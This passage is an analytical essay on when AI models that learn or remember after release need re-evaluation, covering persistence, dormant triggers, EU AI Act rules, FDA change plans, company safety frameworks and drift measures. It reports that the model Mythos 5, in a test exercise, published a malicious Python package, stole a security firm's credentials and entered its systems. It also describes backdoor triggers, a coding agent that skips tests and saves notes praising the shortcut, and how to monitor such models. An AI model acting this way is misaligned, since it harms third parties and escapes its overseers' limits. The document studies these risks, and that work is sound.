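*V*(*p*, *a*, *h*) ≤ *ε*(*p*),

where *ε*(*p*) is the largest influence the evaluator will accept on that path. The system must also remain useful and must not change too much in other respects. The paths might include a model's weights, a cache and several summaries. If an evaluator hasn't tested one of them, the claim that the influence is gone has no support there. The difficulty of deletion thus refines the measurement of persistence, rather than refuting the idea that persistence matters.

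### Damage that outlasts the session

An influence with a short persistence horizon can still cause lasting harm if a system acts on it before it ends. Suppose a payment assistant has the wrong bank account number in its context for two minutes and transfers $50,000 to it. Closing the session removes the account number from the context but doesn't reverse the transfer.

If the assistant writes the wrong account into a shared file, the proposal at least provides a way to count the later sessions that read it. But published code can affect computers that don't run a model, and the definition of reach leaves these out because it covers only users, sessions and model copies.

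Mythos 5 caused this last kind of damage. In its exercise, it found instructions telling a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software, so that the fictional company would install it. The package was online for roughly an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company. The model took that company's credentials and used them to enter more of its systems.

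Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages to check them for malware. This probably limited the damage, but the model hadn't chosen the systems for that reason. Chan reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) that the company found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs. It didn't begin that review until July, although the earliest of the three incidents happened in April.

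The model's claim that the internet was simulated had a short persistence horizon and a narrow reach, since it arose within a single session of one instance, with no coordination between agents. The runs in the incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and this session timed out while the model was preparing another malicious package. PyPI had already removed the earlier package, but neither the removal nor the timeout undid the theft of the credentials.

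Classifying influence by context and weights would have done no better. Anthropic reports no change to the model's weights during the exercise, so a rule triggered only by such changes would not have applied. The influence was dangerous because the model could publish software and use stolen credentials.

A safeguard can also fail because its effect fades quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with an added reminder that the model must interact only with systems named in its task. When the reminder was the last thing in context, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. That rate fell to 55% after one further turn of the model's own activity and to 40% after three, although the reminder was still in context. Without the reminder, the model never stopped.

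Temporary weight changes raise a similar problem. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) found that updating a model's weights while it is in use can weaken its refusals. Software normally discards such an update after the model has answered, which protects later users if nothing else has saved the change. But someone who has already received harmful instructions can keep them.

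To prevent irreversible harm, a check has to come before the action. The post on continual learning describes withholding a weight update until a monitor has approved the output the system would learn from. A bank could also hold a payment assistant's transfers until a person has confirmed the account. The delay slows the process, but it gives someone time to cancel an action that could not be reversed later.

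The objection from consequences is the strongest of those considered here. It shows that persistence and reach are not enough to rank influences by danger, because an influence can be low on both and still cause serious harm. It also considers what the system can do while the influence acts and how much of that anyone can reverse, which neither classification includes.

### Influences that wait for a trigger

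The package that Mythos 5 published was meant to harm its target only when someone installed it. A stored memory can also lie dormant until a particular situation arises. For example, an attacker could store a note with an instruction for a payment assistant to use a different account for invoices above a certain amount, which might appear in only one session in 1,000.

If an evaluator tests 500 randomly chosen sessions, the chance that none contains such an invoice is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. The evaluator would then probably record a persistence horizon of zero. The evaluator would need about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. Across a million sessions, the provider could expect about 1,000 diverted payments. Random testing is almost useless if the trigger is a rare phrase that the attacker supplies later.

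Readable storage helps here because the condition is written in the note. Someone who reads it can immediately test the system with a large invoice. If the same rule is in the weights or in an opaque memory, the evaluator may have to guess the trigger. Two influences with equal persistence and reach can therefore differ in danger.

Attempts to remove an influence from a model can leave dormant influences in place or even activate them. Fine-tuning a model for another purpose may bring back knowledge that it no longer showed after unlearning. Xu and colleagues also cite research in which specially prepared data or removal requests activated backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, or removed a model's refusals. They therefore recommend repeating the tests after later updates, and limit any claim of success to the paths, conditions and times tested.

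Persistence can still be used as a measure when an influence may be dormant, but dormancy affects how to estimate it. Until someone can rule out a trigger, it is safer to estimate the horizon from how long the original or a copy remains in a store the system can use than from the last date a test found a difference.

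## When a change should trigger a new evaluation

Evaluators can't retest an assistant after every message, so they need a rule for which changes require a new evaluation. Under the usual rule, new weights require new tests. If the rule were based on persistence and reach instead, a provider would retest when a change could affect later sessions or other people's sessions. The two rules would differ most for assistants with memory. Existing laws and company policies also use other triggers, such as computing power, intended purpose and measured performance.

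### Unplanned changes under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider must check the system against those requirements in a conformity assessment, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

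The definition doesn't mention weights. Recital 128 in the European Commission's online edition of the Act gives a change of operating system as an example. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which could include adding to a memory file as well as retraining.

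Suppose a hiring tool keeps notes on which applicants managers preferred and uses them to rank later ones. Over several months, the notes lead it to mark down people with career gaps. If the provider did not plan for this and the bias affects compliance, the definition seems to cover the change even though the weights are the same. If the provider documented the memory and assessed how far the rankings might shift, the exception could apply, but only within those limits. Whether the change triggers a new evaluation therefore depends largely on how broadly the provider writes its first assessment, which CERRE calls a strategic choice.

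CERRE gives a similar example in which a personnel department lowers the score applicants need to be shortlisted. Nobody changes the code or the training data, but the tool's risks may change. To settle such cases, CERRE suggests that official guidance list changes to the surrounding system, including new data sources, tools and standing instructions, alongside changes to the model. The analysis appeared in a series that Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other companies supported or contributed to, though its conclusions are the author's own.

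Another of CERRE's examples shows the limits of assessing each product separately. A hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them afterwards. The monitoring system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the first system's estimates. A planned update would make those estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but it would also give the monitoring system inputs unlike those its provider validated it on, so that system may perform worse. The update may not count as a substantial modification of either product. The definition of reach used so far would also exclude this effect unless it included other systems that receive a model's output.

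These requirements don't apply yet. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the dates but did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exception for learning. It also requires the Commission to issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor high-risk systems in use. That monitoring could reveal gradual changes in a memory that no single event would make noticeable.

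According to Legal 500, a transitional rule means that a system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This leaves a gap, because a private employer's hiring tool released in November 2027 could accumulate years of memories without ever needing an assessment, as long as its design stayed the same.

### Computing power as a test for a new model

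The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, a company that modifies someone else's model can become the legal provider of the modified version only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

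Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes it every night with 10²¹ operations would need 10,000 nights, or about 27 years, to reach the threshold, even if every night's training counted towards the total. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* reports that if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it should use a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

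The threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that all later training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so even a nightly update for every user would not create a new model. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, evaluate it.

A memory file involves no training, so it adds nothing to the training compute total, however long it lasts or however many people share it. A large shared memory might in principle meet the underlying test of a significant change in capabilities, but the rule of thumb wouldn't detect it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The guidelines aren't binding, but the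 Commission will base its enforcement on them. It says its approach may change.

A 2026 opinion column in Mint, by a partner at the law firm Trilegal, argues that compute thresholds will fail once models keep learning, because a small model could become highly capable while staying far below them. The column cites an experiment in which a model with a billion parameters wrote its own training notes and went from solving none of a set of puzzles to solving over 70% of them. A large improvement on one narrow task is weak evidence about general capability, but a rise in one dangerous skill could be enough to cause harm.

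The column proposes making organisations that use continually learning models strictly liable for any harm, while developers would be responsible only for building safeguards that survive further learning. This would give a hospital or law firm a reason to test its own version before the law required a new evaluation. The proposal fits less well where the developer runs the updates, as with Cursor's Composer, because the customer has little control over what the model learns.

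### Medical devices with approved plans for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for some changes in advance. In its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

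For example, a plan for software that detects strokes on brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still detects at least 90% of strokes. An updated version that detected only 88% would fall outside the plan. The approach depends on the device's intended use and measured performance, and the manufacturer can change the weights as often as the plan allows.

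The guidance also distinguishes updates that will be identical on every device from those that will vary between hospitals or patients. This distinction is close to that of reach, and it affects how the manufacturer can test the update. One test can cover a shared update, but if devices at a hundred hospitals learn separately, there may be a hundred different versions. A memory that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness would probably need to be included in the plan or lead to a new application. The system doesn't cover general assistants that remember their users unless they are medical devices.

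### Company policies and accumulated memory

AI companies also publish safety frameworks that set out when they will test for dangerous capabilities. Early versions relied mainly on the amount of training. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, since rewritten, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts improved training methods as if they were extra computing power. It also called for one after six months' worth of fine-tuning and better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

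OpenAI's April 2025 framework also covered major changes in how the company deploys an existing model, including significant new features, if they made earlier safety reports inapplicable. Introducing long-term memory could meet that condition, but a year of new entries in that memory would probably count as ordinary use.

In 2025, Mallen wrote in his Redwood Research essay that he knew of no frontier company whose safety policy or published research addressed values spreading through long-term memory. His statement is old and concerns one specific risk, so it doesn't show that companies never test models with a memory. A company that runs such tests still has to decide what the memory should contain.

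To test how an assistant behaves after 180 days of use at 10 sessions a day, evaluators must first simulate 1,800 sessions to build the memory for one user, or 180,000 to represent 100 different users. Shorter histories are quicker to simulate, but tests that use them can miss a failure. Shao and colleagues' customer service agent became much less safe at around the 60th simulated conversation, so a test that stopped after 50 would have found little wrong.

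Evaluators could instead have a program write thousands of plausible memory entries at once. Mallen doubts this would be enough, because a real memory develops through a long chain of causes. For example, a coding agent might skip a slow test, finish early, and save a note recommending the shortcut. The note leads it to skip more tests and save more notes about the time it gained, while advice it rarely uses disappears from the memory. A synthetic memory of the same size could contain similar entries without the pattern that months of selection produced. Mallen adds that a failure may depend on far more accumulated changes than an audit budget could reproduce.

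His argument applies most strongly to rare values that gradually spread. Evaluators can reproduce more common failures with little effort, as the experiment with the customer service agent shows. They could also copy the memories of consenting users during a limited release. Those copies would contain real history, but evaluators would get them only after people had begun using the product, and a rare harmful pattern might not appear in any of them.

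Mallen suggests planting misaligned messages in synthetic memories to see whether a model passes them on. This tests how such messages spread without waiting for one to arise. He also proposes tracking unusual changes in how often agents refer to a memory, and using a copy of the model without memory to monitor the model with memory. The memoryless copy stays close to the version evaluators tested, but it may overlook a harmful action because it lacks the history needed to understand that action.

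*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that automated tools such as Petri can already put a model through thousands of scenarios before release. Including realistic memories would make each round of tests more expensive, and repeating the tests at regular intervals during use would add to the total cost. Mallen notes that the auditing team may already be busy with the next model. According to the post, some companies may test without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over. The post expresses cautious optimism that this will be enough for text memories that can change a model only to a limited extent.

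### Measuring drift from the tested version

An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds for models that learn while in use. A deployed model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and exceeding the limit would trigger a new evaluation. The essay does not specify how to measure the distance.

The size of the change in the weights would be a poor measure of whether a model needs a new evaluation. If a network applies two matrices in succession, multiplying every entry of the first by 10 and dividing every entry of the second by 10 changes the weights greatly but leaves every output the same. Conversely, a small adapter can greatly change a model's refusals. A measure based on the model's answers to a fixed set of questions avoids both problems and works equally well for changes in memory.

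Such a measure needs enough questions that chance alone rarely triggers a new evaluation. Suppose the limit is a fall of two percentage points in refusals, and the tested version and tonight's version both refuse 99% of harmful requests. If evaluators try each version on its own random sample of 100 requests, tonight's version will look at least two points worse about 13% of the time. Nightly comparisons would then produce a false alarm roughly every eight nights. With samples of 1,000, false alarms would almost never happen.

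Evaluators also have to compare each version with the one they originally tested. A model that loses 0.1 points a night looks almost unchanged beside the previous night's version, but after 180 nights it has lost 18 points.

The essay also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns from deployment, so that investigators can trace how its behaviour changed. For text memory, a provider could keep dated versions of the file. For weights, it would have to keep the training examples and the order in which the model received them. Either kind of log would contain material from users' conversations, and keeping that material would conflict with users' requests to delete it.

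Another proposal is to separate stable components, which contain safety behaviours, from plastic ones, which learn. A frozen model with a personal adapter or a memory file already has this separation. But keeping the stable part unchanged doesn't guarantee the same effect if the plastic part can change its inputs, as happened when Shao and colleagues' coding agent read its own notes.

Finally, the essay suggests replacing one-time approval with continuous certification, which would give regulators a real-time view of a model's behaviour. It notes that a model could learn from repeated tests how to pass them. Evaluators could avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it, as long as nothing from the tests enters the training data or memory of the version in use. The essay also proposes that evaluation reports state how long their results remain valid. It describes all of these measures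 as undeveloped. They are intended for models whose weights change, though most would also be useful for memory.

### Four changes under the two rules

Evaluators have to run a test to measure behavioural drift, so they can't use a limit on drift to decide when to run that test. They need another trigger, preferably one they can apply without testing the model first. An engineer can usually tell from a system's design whether its weights change, how long it stores information and who shares that information.

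One possible rule requires a new evaluation whenever the weights used to produce answers change. Another requires one whenever a new influence can outlast its session or reach another user.

| Change | Weight rule | Persistence and reach rule |
|---|---|---|
| A document used in one session | No new evaluation | No new evaluation |
| A new entry in a user's memory file | No new evaluation | New evaluation |
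| An adapter discarded after each request | New evaluation for every request | No new evaluation |
| A nightly update shared by all users | New evaluation every night | New evaluation every night |

For the document, both rules rely on tests before release, which should include documents with hidden instructions because a single session can be enough to cause lasting harm. If the assistant saves a summary of the document in its memory, the persistence and reach rule would apply.

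The weight rule requires no evaluation when a memory file changes, so it misses any weakening of the model's refusals that the file causes. The other rule would be unworkable if applied literally. If a million users' memory files each gain two entries a day, the provider would have to run 2 million evaluations a day. At 1,000 questions per evaluation, the model would have to answer 2 billion questions a day. The provider would also have to use everyone's private notes.

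Because the same software manages all the files, the provider could test the memory feature on a sample of histories and retest it when changing a setting that affects persistence, reach or write access. For example, the provider might keep entries for a year instead of a month, let a team share one memory, or allow the assistant to save material from web pages. These changes don't alter the weights, but each could make a false or malicious entry affect many more sessions. The provider would still need to sample real use occasionally, because a memory can become harmful even if no setting changes.

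The rules lead to opposite conclusions about the temporary adapter. Under the weight rule, the provider would have to evaluate a new model before answering each request, which would make the method useless. The persistence and reach rule avoids this problem but doesn't cover harm during the request, such as harm from the weakened refusals that Antonelli and colleagues found. Evaluators should therefore test the update procedure before release, using inputs designed to defeat the model's safeguards. They should also check that the software discards the adapter, even after a crash.

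Both rules require a new evaluation after each shared nightly update, even when that isn't feasible. If a full evaluation takes three weeks, there will be 21 newer versions by the time the results arrive. The post on continual learning predicts that some companies will release versions only as often as they can test them thoroughly. Another option is to run a short test every night and a full evaluation at longer intervals or when the short test shows too much drift.

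CERRE notes that, under EU product rules, a company need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected. This could save much work when a provider replaces one filter or connects one new tool. It helps less with a nightly update to all the weights, because the provider would need to show which behaviours the update left unchanged, and that may require repeating the tests.
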